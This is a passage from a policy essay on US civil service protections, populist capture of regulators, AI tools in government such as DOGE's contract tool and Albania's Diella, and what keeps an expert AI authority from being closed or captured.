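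Bednar suspects the administration started with senior staff because classifying them as policymakers is easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. But many of the jobs on the first list have little to do with making policy. The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* counts at least 529 legal positions, 342 in budgeting and finance, and 288 in human resources. The CDC had 94 positions on the list, and Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians among them.

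The list also includes 452 positions at 13 independent boards and commissions. Staff at these bodies can now lose their jobs as easily as the commissioners above them, so neither group can do much to resist a president who wants a particular decision.

The category has since started to spread to junior jobs. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* found 137 job adverts in August 2026 for posts that would or might fall under it. The posts included airport security officers, an electronics engineer and staff who support administrative law judges, the officials who hear disputes inside agencies. Some of these jobs may never be placed in the category, but outsiders will struggle to find out which, because the June list gave only job titles and agencies, not grades or numbers of employees.

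### Where do the lawsuits stand?

Unions and advocacy groups have challenged the new category in several lawsuits. They argue that Congress meant the 1978 exemption for political appointees, who leave with the president they serve. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) makes this argument on behalf of a whistleblower group and an association of federal employees and retirees. Bednar finds support for it in the committee reports on the 1978 law and in later statutes that use the same phrase to define a "political appointee". OPM replies that courts should follow a law's text rather than what committees wrote about it, and that the later definitions apply only within the statutes that contain them.

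The challengers also argue that job protection is a kind of property, which the Constitution doesn't let the government take away without notice and a hearing.

Neither of the two main cases had produced a ruling on the new category by autumn 2026. In Washington, the government asked the judge in August to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the two sides were still filing arguments in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. Seven affected employees asked to give evidence under pseudonyms, and the government opposed their request. The other case, in Maryland, combines suits by three groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026).

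The administration has also fired some career employees directly, on the theory that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, overrides civil service law. If the courts accepted this, the president could dismiss any career employee without using a special job category. In October 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled that such firings were unlawful (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). In June, a full federal appeals court had taken the rare step of agreeing to hear another challenge to them (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026).

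### The government's case

OPM argues that the old protections made it too hard to remove staff who do poor work or resist an elected president's policies. A president has to delegate hundreds of thousands of legal duties and can't personally check how officials carry them out. This reasoning extends Roberts's accountability argument in *Slaughter* from commissioners to career staff.

OPM's final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), also uses history to argue that a professional civil service can exist without strong protection against dismissal. The reformers who ended the patronage system in 1883 required competitive exams for hiring but deliberately left most dismissals to managers' discretion. They reasoned that a president has little to gain from firing staff for political reasons if he can't give the jobs to his supporters. Most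 employees who weren't veterans had no right to an outside appeal until the second half of the twentieth century.

That argument works best against patronage. A president who wants to suppress a finding gains from firing the person who made it, even if he can't choose her replacement. The history also doesn't show how well staff could resist such pressure before they had the right to appeal.

To show that the system needs changing, OPM cites supervisors who say that removing poor performers is very difficult. The problem is real, but the new category is an odd solution. Poor performers can be anywhere in the workforce, whereas the June order covers less than half a percent of it, chosen by position rather than by quality of work. OPM responds that bad work does the most harm in influential jobs.

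Resistance to the president's policies fits the choice of jobs better. OPM says staff at the Environmental Protection Agency resisted the first Trump administration. Bednar accepts that career staff sometimes delay policies they dislike but doubts they do so often. In interviews from the Reagan years, career officials generally accepted that political appointees had the final say. The first Trump administration also repealed the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's main limit on power plants' carbon emissions, despite the alleged resistance. Some of what appointees call resistance may be honest disagreement about the evidence. For example, an official who says a rule will cause more deaths than an appointee claims could be obstructing the policy or doing her job.

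Bednar thinks the stated reasons are partly a pretext. He quotes Vought, who said of federal employees, "We want to put them in trauma."

The public comments on the rule show that opponents were well organised, but they don't show what the public thought. OPM received roughly 40,500 comments, of which 94 percent opposed the rule and 5 percent supported it. People who comment on a personnel rule are mostly those it affects or groups that campaign on the issue, and one commenter claimed to represent 3,200 submissions.

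### Does political control make agencies work better?

Three well-known studies bear on this question, though none of them tests the new category directly.

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis, compared the performance grades of programmes run by political appointees with those of programmes run by career managers. The grades came from the George W. Bush administration, which had no obvious reason to mark down its own appointees. The appointees' programmes got systematically lower grades, even after Lewis allowed for differences between the programmes. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was linked to better grades, whereas career managers' longer tenure and experience in the same bureau were. The study suggests that agencies lose something when experienced people leave, but it compares types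 of manager, and career managers who lose their protection keep their experience if they stay.

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the towns should otherwise be alike. Towns with a new party in power replaced more school staff, and test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Scores didn't fall in local schools outside the mayor's control, so a general local decline is an unlikely explanation. The effect is small, but it came from ordinary changes of government.

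The third study gives the government's case some support. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They followed the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, through changes of president. Cost overruns on an officer's contracts were about 8 percent higher when her party was out of power, so staff who disagree with the president do seem to work somewhat less well.

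The researchers' evidence pointed to lower morale rather than sabotage, however, and the threat of dismissal is unlikely to raise morale. Replacing these officers with supporters of the president might remove the 8 percent penalty, but the agency would lose their experience, and the next president from the other party would face the same problem.

In Bednar's research on rulemaking under three administrations, the strength of an agency's workforce best predicted whether a president completed his planned rules. The president's control over the agency and the staff's agreement with him made little difference. Agencies with strong workforces may also have easier rules to write, so this doesn't prove that better staff caused the success. The first Trump administration lost more than 78 percent of the court cases against its regulations, and Bednar blames this partly on its sidelining of experienced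 staff.

The closest comparison to Schedule Policy/Career is the American states that let managers dismiss staff at will. A study by the Partnership for Public Service found no consistent improvement in performance in those states and a greater risk of politically motivated firings. The Partnership campaigns for a nonpartisan civil service, but the other evidence also gives little reason to expect staff to work better when they are easier to fire.

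### An evaluator who finds a problem

Suppose the law requires a government office to test powerful AI models before their release. An evaluator finds that a new model gives dangerous help with designing a virus, and her report would delay the release by three months. The White House wants the model out now because a foreign competitor is about to release its own.

If a career employee who reports a danger has ordinary civil service protection, her managers can overrule her, rewrite her summary or move her to other work. But to dismiss her, they must give reasons that could survive an appeal, and an appeal would create a record of what she found. Under Schedule Policy/Career, they could dismiss her within days. Punishing her for reporting the danger would still be illegal, but her complaint of retaliation would go to the department's own lawyers.

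Managers may not need to fire anyone to keep a finding quiet, because fear of dismissal can stop staff from disclosing it. Suppose five evaluators know about a problem and each has an independent 20 percent chance of speaking out if their managers bury it. The chance that at least one speaks out is 67 percent. If the risk of dismissal cuts each evaluator's chance to 5 percent, the combined chance falls to 23 percent.

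An evaluator can lack job security even outside the new category. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, has advertised for someone to evaluate whether biological AI models threaten national security. According to the advert from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the job may begin with a one-year trial. At the end, the agency must dismiss the new employee unless it certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest", and it may consider its own "needs and interests" when deciding. A manager who disliked a report she wrote during that year could get rid of her by not signing the certificate.

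The evaluator may also have misjudged the danger, or she may oppose the president's AI policy and be prolonging the tests to obstruct it. A government that could never remove such a person would give her a veto over policy. Even if she is right about the danger, it is a political judgement whether a three-month delay is worth the harm to national security.

But an elected leader can make that judgement without controlling what the evaluator writes. The president could read an accurate report and release the model anyway, and voters could later judge the decision. If he can threaten the author into changing the report, voters may never learn that there was a risk. Protecting staff therefore supports democratic control in this case, provided the report becomes public or at least reaches Congress.

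Unlike most civil servants, AI evaluators have well-paid alternatives. This could make them braver, since they have less to lose if they are fired. But many of those alternatives are at the companies whose models they test, so an evaluator who fears dismissal has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The government also has trouble matching the companies' pay, and people it hires into Schedule Policy/Career typically can't receive recruitment bonuses or help with student loans. Removing job security would make it even harder to recruit the people it most needs.

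## Do populist governments reject experts or take over their tools?

Many populist leaders campaign against experts but, once in office, keep the expert agencies and take control of them. These agencies can still grant licences, inspect companies and impose fines, and the leader can influence who benefits. *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State* (Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban, 2025) calls this "conversion", meaning that an institution survives but serves a new purpose. An AI authority could be taken over in the same way without any public demand to close it.

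### Three kinds of populist government

Populists agree that a corrupt elite has betrayed the people but differ on what to do with the state. In *There are no independent regulators under populist rule*, the political scientists Labanino and Dobbins distinguish three approaches. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants a much smaller state and set out to abolish whole ministries. Viktor Orbán, who returned to power in Hungary in 2010, centralised the state and put party loyalists in important posts. Andrej Babiš, a billionaire who led the Czech government from 2017 to 2021, promised government by competent managers.

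Even a leader who wants to shrink the state may want some of its tools. In July 2024, while Milei was cutting ministries and public jobs, his security ministry set up a unit to predict crimes with AI.

Governments can control a regulator without closing it. According to Yesilkagit and colleagues, they can move some of its powers to a ministry, appoint loyalists to run it, cut its budget or require government approval for its main decisions. The book *Populism and Antitrust* describes similar pressures on the agencies that police monopolies and cartels, including political appointments and a loss of expert staff.

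Yesilkagit and colleagues argue that most regulators are more vulnerable than courts or central banks, because few people know them well enough to defend them. But they cite a collection of studies in which politicians often politicised independent agencies and rarely took their powers away permanently, so most governments seem satisfied with controlling them.

Control of regulators also gives a government power over business. In Hungary, Turkey and Malaysia, ruling politicians reshaped regulators to benefit their business allies. In return, populist governments may expect firms to invest more or create jobs. A company that accepts a government's help against its regulator could therefore lose its independence.

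### Who gets to meet the regulator?

In 2019 and 2020 Labanino and Dobbins surveyed more than 400 interest groups in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. The groups worked on energy, healthcare or higher education, and included patients' associations and professional bodies. The survey measured how often each group had met regulators over twelve months and how much access it had to the governing parties and parliamentary committees. At the time, populists governed Czechia, Hungary and Poland, but not Slovenia.

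In the three countries under populist rule, groups with good political connections could expect to meet regulators about once a month, while excluded groups could expect one meeting a year at most. In Slovenia, groups met regulators about twice a year whether or not they had political connections. Czechia did slightly worse than Poland, although its government claimed to be run by managers and its democracy had declined much less. Babiš's promise of expert government evidently didn't open regulators to outside experts who lacked political connections. Groups that invested in expertise still got slightly more meetings.

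The article's title overstates this evidence. Only one of the four countries, Slovenia, had no populist government, and its unusually strong tradition of formal bargaining between the state, employers and unions might explain the difference. A single survey also can't show whether connections mattered as much before the populists took office. Changes over time give the theory some support. The Loop's *Interest groups in Central and Eastern Europe have become an endangered species* reports that policymaking became less open to outside groups in Czechia under Babiš, and in Slovenia after the populist Janez Janša took office in 2020. But meetings measure access rather than influence, and none of the four governments shared Milei's aim of dismantling the state.

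Italy is a counterexample involving AI. In March 2023, under Giorgia Meloni's right-wing populist government, the national data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate, but the authority lifted it only after OpenAI made changes. European Union law requires data protection authorities to be independent, which probably helped. That requirement can't be complete protection, because EU law also requires independent energy regulators, and the survey in Hungary and Poland included energy groups.

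### Turkey's central bank

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained control of Turkey's central bank without abolishing it. In 2018 he took the power to appoint and dismiss its governor by decree. He believed, against mainstream economics, that high interest rates cause inflation. Between July 2019 and March 2021 he dismissed three governors, the last of them two days after the bank raised its main rate from 17 to 19 percent. The next governor cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere that year, but few countries had inflation nearly that high.

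Throughout this period the bank stayed open, and the law still named stable prices as its main goal. Keeping the bank also helped Erdoğan when he changed course after winning re-election in 2023. His new appointees raised interest rates to 50 percent within a year, without having to rebuild the bank first.

Political control did make the bank's promises less believable, however, because Turkish businesses now know that one man can reverse its policy. Yesilkagit and colleagues report that when populists undermine central banks, investors often withdraw money and the currency falls. Interference with other regulators may not have such quick consequences. If a leader forced an AI authority to approve an unsafe model, the currency would not fall in response, and the public might learn of the mistake only after an accident.

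### Why populism and technocracy combine

Babiš combines populism, which is commonly seen as a revolt against experts, with a promise of government by managers. The political scientists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti call this combination technopopulism, meaning politics that claims both to speak for the whole people and to have the competence to solve its problems. In an interview about their book, *The New Logic of Democratic Politics* (Laczó, 2021), Bickerton explains why the two claims go together.

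One reason is that populists and technocrats are both hostile to political parties and organised interests. Technocrats think parties let special interests take over policy, while populists see parties as the establishment. Both would rather avoid the bargaining through which parties, unions and business groups settle their differences.

Populists and technocrats also claim to act for everyone. A farmers' party openly represents one group and accepts that other groups want different things. A technocrat claims to know the correct policy, and a populist claims to know what the people really want, so those who disagree with either seem wrong rather than seeming to have different interests. Bickerton thinks this explains why politics has become so hostile even though parties disagree less about policy than they did a century ago.

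One of his examples is Italy's Five Star Movement. Its co-founder, the comedian Beppe Grillo, attacked the government of the economist Mario Monti without dismissing competence. He said a housewife who had managed a family budget would make a better finance minister. In 2021 the movement joined a government led by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank.

Bickerton links technopopulism to the decline of mass parties, unions and churches since the 1960s. These organisations connected daily life to politics and let people act together. Without them, he argues, people feel powerless however often politicians invoke "the people". In *Interview with Carlo Invernizzi Accetti* (Invernizzi Accetti and Gordon-Farleigh, 2023), Invernizzi Accetti rejects the idea that the right amount of technocracy can balance populism, and wants to strengthen the organisations between citizens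 and the state. If he is right, giving an AI authority more independent experts wouldn't by itself answer the populist complaint.

The theory is hard to test, because almost every successful politician claims to be competent and to speak for the people. Bickerton accepts that both appeals are as old as democracy. The survey of interest groups also fits the theory only partly, because these governments seem to reject only the intermediaries who are not their allies. If they rejected all bargaining with organised interests, they should keep every group at a distance, but groups friendly to the Czech government could expect to meet regulators every month.

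### Using AI in place of officials

AI suits technopopulist politics because a leader can present it as more capable than officials and free of party loyalties, personal ties and financial interests. But someone has to choose the system and give it instructions, and that person gains influence that officials used to share.

DOGE, the White House cost-cutting unit, relied heavily on software engineers. One of them, Sahil Lavingia, built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. Lavingia, who had no experience in healthcare or government, said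 that other people checked the list before any final decision and that he would never advise anyone simply to follow the tool's output.

DOGE also built a tool to find federal rules to repeal. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. A department employee said the tool had made several errors, including flagging correctly written rules as misreadings of the law.

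Newer models can read a whole contract and would make fewer of these mistakes. But whether a contract is wasteful depends partly on the government's goals, which a better model doesn't determine. If the instructions treat research or staff training as inessential, a more accurate tool will find more research and training contracts to cancel.

Albania went further in its publicity, though not in practice. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. Rama leads an established party and isn't an obvious populist, but his promise combined an appeal to popular anger at corruption with a claim to superior competence. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website, where people register vehicles and request documents. Fortune (2025) reported that it appeared on a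 screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and told legislators it was there to help people, not replace them.

In a written reply published by Transitions Online, Rama's office said that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions by itself and that the people and institutions using it remain responsible. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026. Brojka's understanding, in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), is that the government will buy a different system for tenders. A 2024 amendment to Albania's procurement law lets officials use AI to help draft requests for bids, run digital auctions and monitor contracts, but it doesn't specify who is liable when the AI makes a mistake.

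In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition legislators to the decrees behind Diella's appointment, partly because the legislators lacked standing. The court also said that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, or replace anyone's accountability (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). Diella therefore keeps its title, but the title gives it no legal authority.

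The agency that built Diella is under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. Even if the officials are innocent, the case shows a weakness in Rama's promise, because an AI system can't be more trustworthy than the people who control it. Brojka adds that a system trained on records of corrupt tenders could learn to favour the same companies.

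A dishonest official wouldn't need to falsify the AI's assessments. Suppose a system fairly scores two bids out of 100, and the government decides how much weight to give price and quality.

| | Price score | Quality score | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Bidder B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

An official who knows the likely bids can choose the winner by changing the scoring weights. With human assessors, he might have to persuade or threaten several people, any of whom could report him. AI can reduce petty corruption among assessors while making it easier for one person at the top to decide the result. Publishing the weights before anyone bids would help, provided the government couldn't change them afterwards.

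### Would a leader keep an AI authority or close it?

A leader who values AI would have good reasons to keep an AI authority and control it. The authority might be able to delay products, demand confidential test results and decide who may build the most powerful systems. A leader who closed it would lose that power over some of the world's richest companies. By taking control instead, the leader could reward friendly companies and threaten others, while keeping staff who understand the technology. Such a leader therefore seems more likely to take over an AI authority than to abolish it, at least if the authority has strong powers.

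But some populist governments have closed technical bodies. In December 2024 Mexico's governing party, Morena, changed the constitution to abolish seven autonomous agencies, including those responsible for competition, telecommunications and access to government information. Former president Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who proposed the change, had long complained that such agencies were expensive and served private interests. This is the kind of abolition the backlash argument predicts, although politicians led it.

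Mexico then created new competition and telecommunications regulators with closer ties to the government, which looks more like capture. It created them partly because its trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires authorities in these fields. It gave most of the work on access to information to a ministry instead of a new independent body. A government can use a competition regulator against companies, but an information institute is mostly a check on the government itself, and the old one could order officials to release documents they wanted to keep secret.

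A US example closer to AI shows that a leader who values a technology may still close teams that understand it. On his first day back in office, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, and made it the base for DOGE. Six weeks later, his administration closed 18F, another team of government technologists, which built software for federal agencies. DOGE wanted technical skill, but it already had engineers it trusted.

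These few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that different parts of an AI authority would face different dangers. A leader would have most reason to capture the office that licenses models or fines companies. An office that evaluates models and publishes warnings about those the government uses would be much less useful to him, and he might close it or move its work to a ministry that keeps the results private. A leader with Milei's view of the state might close the licensing office too. Putting all these functions in one body could protect the evaluators from closure, since the leader would want to keep the rest, but if he captured that body he would control the evaluators as well.

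A captured authority could do more harm than a closed one, because people might trust an approval that a political leader had ordered. If the government closed the authority, they would at least know that nobody was checking AI systems for them. Counting surviving agencies would also be a misleading way to judge whether insulation from politics works, because the count would include captured agencies such as Turkey's central bank.

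## Which insulated agencies survive, and does public attention protect them?

American agencies close more often than most people think, but those insulated from the president have usually lasted longer than the rest. Public attention has protected agencies less consistently. Some well-known agencies have strong defenders, but publicity has also made agencies a target.

### How often do agencies close?

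In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only about 15 percent of the federal agencies he listed for 1923 no longer existed by 1973. But his method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, and he looked only at agencies inside executive departments.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, traced 426 agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 251 (59 percent) had closed by the end of that period. (The article prints 62 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.) Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its separate identity, even if its work continued elsewhere. For example, four narcotics agencies disappeared when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, although the government was expanding its fight against drugs. Many of these closures therefore weren't defeats for the agencies'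 supporters.

Lewis compared risks using the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. His figures imply an average hazard of just under 4 percent a year. At a constant 4 percent, an agency has a 66 percent chance of lasting ten years. Lewis found that the hazard was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president was from a different party than the president under whom the agency began. That would raise a 4 percent hazard to 6.7 percent and cut the chance of lasting ten years to 50 percent. Agencies were in most danger when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at their creation and the other party now controlled both, which Lewis estimated more than tripled the hazard.

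### Does insulation help agencies last?

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used almost the same list of agencies to test directly whether insulation affects survival. He estimated each type of agency's chance of surviving fifty years, holding its other characteristics at their average.

| Feature | Agencies with it | Agencies without it |
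|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |
| Has regulatory duties | About 48% | About 25% |

Limits on how many of an agency's leaders could come from one party more than doubled its chance of survival. Lewis argues that Congress keeps agencies whose policies it likes. A new president can change the White House's direction abruptly, while the typical member of Congress's views change slowly, so an agency that presidents can't redirect tends to stay close to what Congress wants. Lewis assumed that closeness rather than measuring agencies' policies.

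The results are less encouraging for an AI authority than they look. The largest difference, for budget review, rests on only 39 agencies, including the railway company Amtrak and several offices that work for Congress. Fixed terms, the closest thing in the study to for-cause protection, had an effect small enough to be due to chance. A board or commission without such protections was less likely to survive than an agency with a single head. The data also end in 1997, when presidents still couldn't dismiss most commissioners at will.

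Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to close as bodies that represented consumers and other groups. A shift to a government with very different policies had no detectable effect on closures, although insulated agencies should be easier to close in Britain, where one party often controls both the government and Parliament. Regulators may survive because closing one makes investors doubt the government's other promises. But Greasley and Hanretty also suggest that agencies may adapt to each new government's wishes, in which case they survived partly by being less independent.

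### When is an agency most at risk?

One older theory held that agencies are in most danger when they are new, because they gain supporters as they age. Theories of insulation implied that an agency is safest at first, while the coalition that created it is still in power. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination rose at first, peaked and then fell. They put the peak at five years in one part of the article and twelve in another, and their evidence is weaker for the early rise than for the later fall.

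They explain the pattern by how politicians learn about agencies. At first, nobody knows whether a new agency will be competent or loyal. Agencies rarely make the news, and that news is usually bad. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, politicians wait until failures accumulate. For instance, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after many of the savings institutions it regulated collapsed. In their model, each quiet year counts in an agency's favour, so an agency that avoids serious failure for long enough becomes fairly safe.

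Insulation may be a handicap in an agency's early years. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 federal bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Bodies outside any existing agency, and those run by a board, were more likely than others to close at first, but less likely to after about six years. This might be because a new independent body has no parent department to defend it. The finding is tentative, because many of these bodies were emergency responses to the Depression, and two measures of distance from the president gave opposite results. If it holds more widely, an AI authority would be most vulnerable in its early years, when it would be making its first controversial decisions.

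### The case for staying obscure

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that organised business usually wins on complicated issues that voters ignore. His main example is the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few people base their vote on such rules, so politicians gain little by mastering them and defer to company managers, who know the subject. When voters start to care, as they did about executives' pay, politicians compete for their support and business loses much of its advantage.

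Culpepper's theory is about who gets their way, not which agencies survive, but it implies that politicians gain little from attacking a regulator voters have never heard of. Obscurity could therefore protect an AI authority from abolition but make capture by the industry more likely, since few others would be paying attention.

British evidence suggests that media attention can put an agency at risk. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) examined agencies working for ministers between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Meeting performance targets didn't make an agency safer, though having its own income helped somewhat. MPSA's *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information* describes a British review of about 400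 independent bodies, 32 percent of which lost their independence. Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair, who studied the review, argue that a high media profile made ministers' decisions harder to predict, because ministers were no longer relying mainly on what civil servants told them.

An insulated agency may be unable to stay obscure. *Why do some public agencies attract more media attention than others?* (Policy & Politics, 2019) reports that large agencies and those legally independent of ministers attract more coverage.

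Obscure American agencies did well in the 2026 budget. President Trump asked Congress to end funding for 46 agencies and programmes, including the little-known board that investigates chemical accidents. Congress rejected 44 of the requests, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*. One of the two it granted was to end funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported the country's best-known public television and radio networks. This fits the view that obscurity protects agencies, but Republicans had accused those networks of liberal bias for decades and might have opposed them just as strongly had they been less famous.

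### Reputation as a defence

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, supports the opposite view. Carpenter argues that the agency's power came largely from its reputation among doctors, scientists, patients, drug companies and members of Congress. A politician who attacked the FDA risked taking the blame for the next dangerous medicine. Drug companies resented its delays, but its approval persuaded doctors to prescribe their products.

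Much of that reputation came from the thalidomide disaster, which mostly happened outside the United States. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. It was on sale in West Germany, Britain and many other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. When American newspapers reported the story in 1962, Kelsey became a national hero and Congress gave the FDA more power over new drugs.

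The FDA has since lost much of its popularity, but it remains open and companies still need its approval. Its reputation has done less to protect it from political control. In March 2025 Peter Marks, its chief vaccine regulator, resigned after the health department told him to leave or be fired.

### The Federal Reserve and the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972, had little public reputation to draw on. Like the Federal Reserve, it employed experts and didn't have to send its budget to the White House for review. Six members of Congress from each party sat on its board.

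In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the OTA. Republican leaders said they wanted to save money, but the office cost only about $22 million a year. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented its move into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original remit. Insulation from the president did not protect the OTA, because Congress was both its client and its source of money. Few people outside Congress lost anything immediately when it closed.

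The same Congress wanted to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts, which was far better known and had enraged conservatives by funding art they considered obscene. Congress cut its budget by about 40 percent but did not close it. Arts organisations across the country received grants from the endowment and lobbied to save it. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate*, which examines both cases, argues that a strong network of supporting organisations helps an agency resist closure. The endowment's fame had brought it enemies as well as friends, so its organised supporters explain its survival better than its fame does.

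The Fed has strong defenders too. Banks depend on its payment systems and emergency loans. It also earns its own income, so Congress can't close it by leaving it out of the annual budget. A politician who weakens most agencies might never see the damage, but investors react quickly when a president threatens the Fed. On the morning of July 16, 2025, share prices and the dollar fell within minutes of reports that Trump might soon fire the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and recovered when Trump said this was unlikely.

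But markets don't always respond so strongly. They barely moved that August when Trump announced he was dismissing Lisa Cook from the Fed's board, and the Fed later kept its legal protection by a single vote in the Supreme Court. Investors may have stayed calm because they expected the courts to protect Cook. If so, their confidence in the courts weakened the market pressure that also helps protect the Fed.

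Research on other countries also suggests that markets can restrain a leader. In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023), Michael Gavin and Mark Manger find that populist leaders put more public pressure on central banks and are more likely to get the interest rates they want, unless financial markets hold them back. But markets did not stop Turkey's President Erdoğan, who kept pushing for lower rates even as the lira lost more than 40 percent of its value against the dollar in 2021.

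The Fed and the OTA differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their fates which difference mattered most. The Fed sets policy for the whole economy, while the OTA wrote reports. Even if nobody had heard of the Fed, it would have been much harder to close than the OTA.

### What would protect an AI authority?

These cases suggest that an agency's fame, the visibility of its benefits and the strength of its organised supporters do not always go together, although debates about salience often treat them as the same thing.

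| | Is it well known? | Can people see its benefits? | Who loses at once if it closes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Partly | Banks and investors |
| FDA | Yes | Occasionally | Drug companies and patients awaiting new drugs |
| National Endowment for the Arts | Yes | Yes, at events it funds | Arts organisations |
| OTA | No | Rarely | Almost nobody outside Congress |
| USAID | Yes | Mostly abroad | Contractors, charities and people receiving aid |

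USAID's closure shows that an agency's supporters need political power, as well as something to lose, to protect it. Charities and contractors lost income immediately and went to court, but they couldn't save the agency. Most of the people who depended on its work were foreigners, who couldn't vote in US elections.

An AI authority that could block popular products would probably become famous even if it avoided publicity. Fame alone would be poor protection, because it would also give anyone who attacked the authority a larger audience.

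The benefits of an AI authority would be hard to see, because its greatest successes would be disasters that didn't happen. Suppose a voter thinks three things equally likely: AI was never very dangerous, AI is dangerous and the authority prevents disasters, or AI is dangerous and the authority is useless. In the third case, she expects a 20 percent chance of disaster each year. After ten years without one, the probability she gives the third case falls from 33 to 5 percent, and the other two each rise to about 47 percent. She is now more confident that the authority works, but her belief that nobody needs it has grown by the same amount.

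This problem didn't arise with thalidomide because other countries had approved the drug, so Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them. An AI authority might get similar evidence if another country released a system the authority had blocked and the system caused harm there. It would get none if the harm crossed borders or if every country blocked the system. The authority could also publish the dangerous faults it found before a system's release, but a company that had fixed them would say its product was now safe, and some faults would be too dangerous to describe in public.

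Organised supporters could help protect an AI authority from closure. The companies it regulated might welcome its closure unless its approval was worth something to them. Lawmakers could make that approval valuable, for instance by letting hospitals and banks buy only approved systems, or by limiting the legal liability of companies that passed the authority's tests. Closing the authority would then disrupt sales immediately, and companies that had already paid to comply would have a reason to defend it against rivals that hadn't. But an authority that relied on AI companies for its political survival would find it harder to refuse them.

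## When has public anger reformed an expert agency without destroying it?

An agency under attack can survive by changing. Between 1978 and 2000, public or political anger forced changes to drug approval, consumer protection and tax collection in the United States, and to food safety in Britain. Governments kept all four services going, but the reforms of consumer protection and tax collection made the law harder to enforce. The results differed largely because the critics wanted different things.

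### AIDS activists and the FDA

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The trials took years, and many people with AIDS didn't have that long to live. In 1988 AZT was the only approved drug that attacked the virus, and patients were smuggling in others from abroad. That July the FDA agreed to let them import small amounts for their own use, but activists wanted the agency to go much further.

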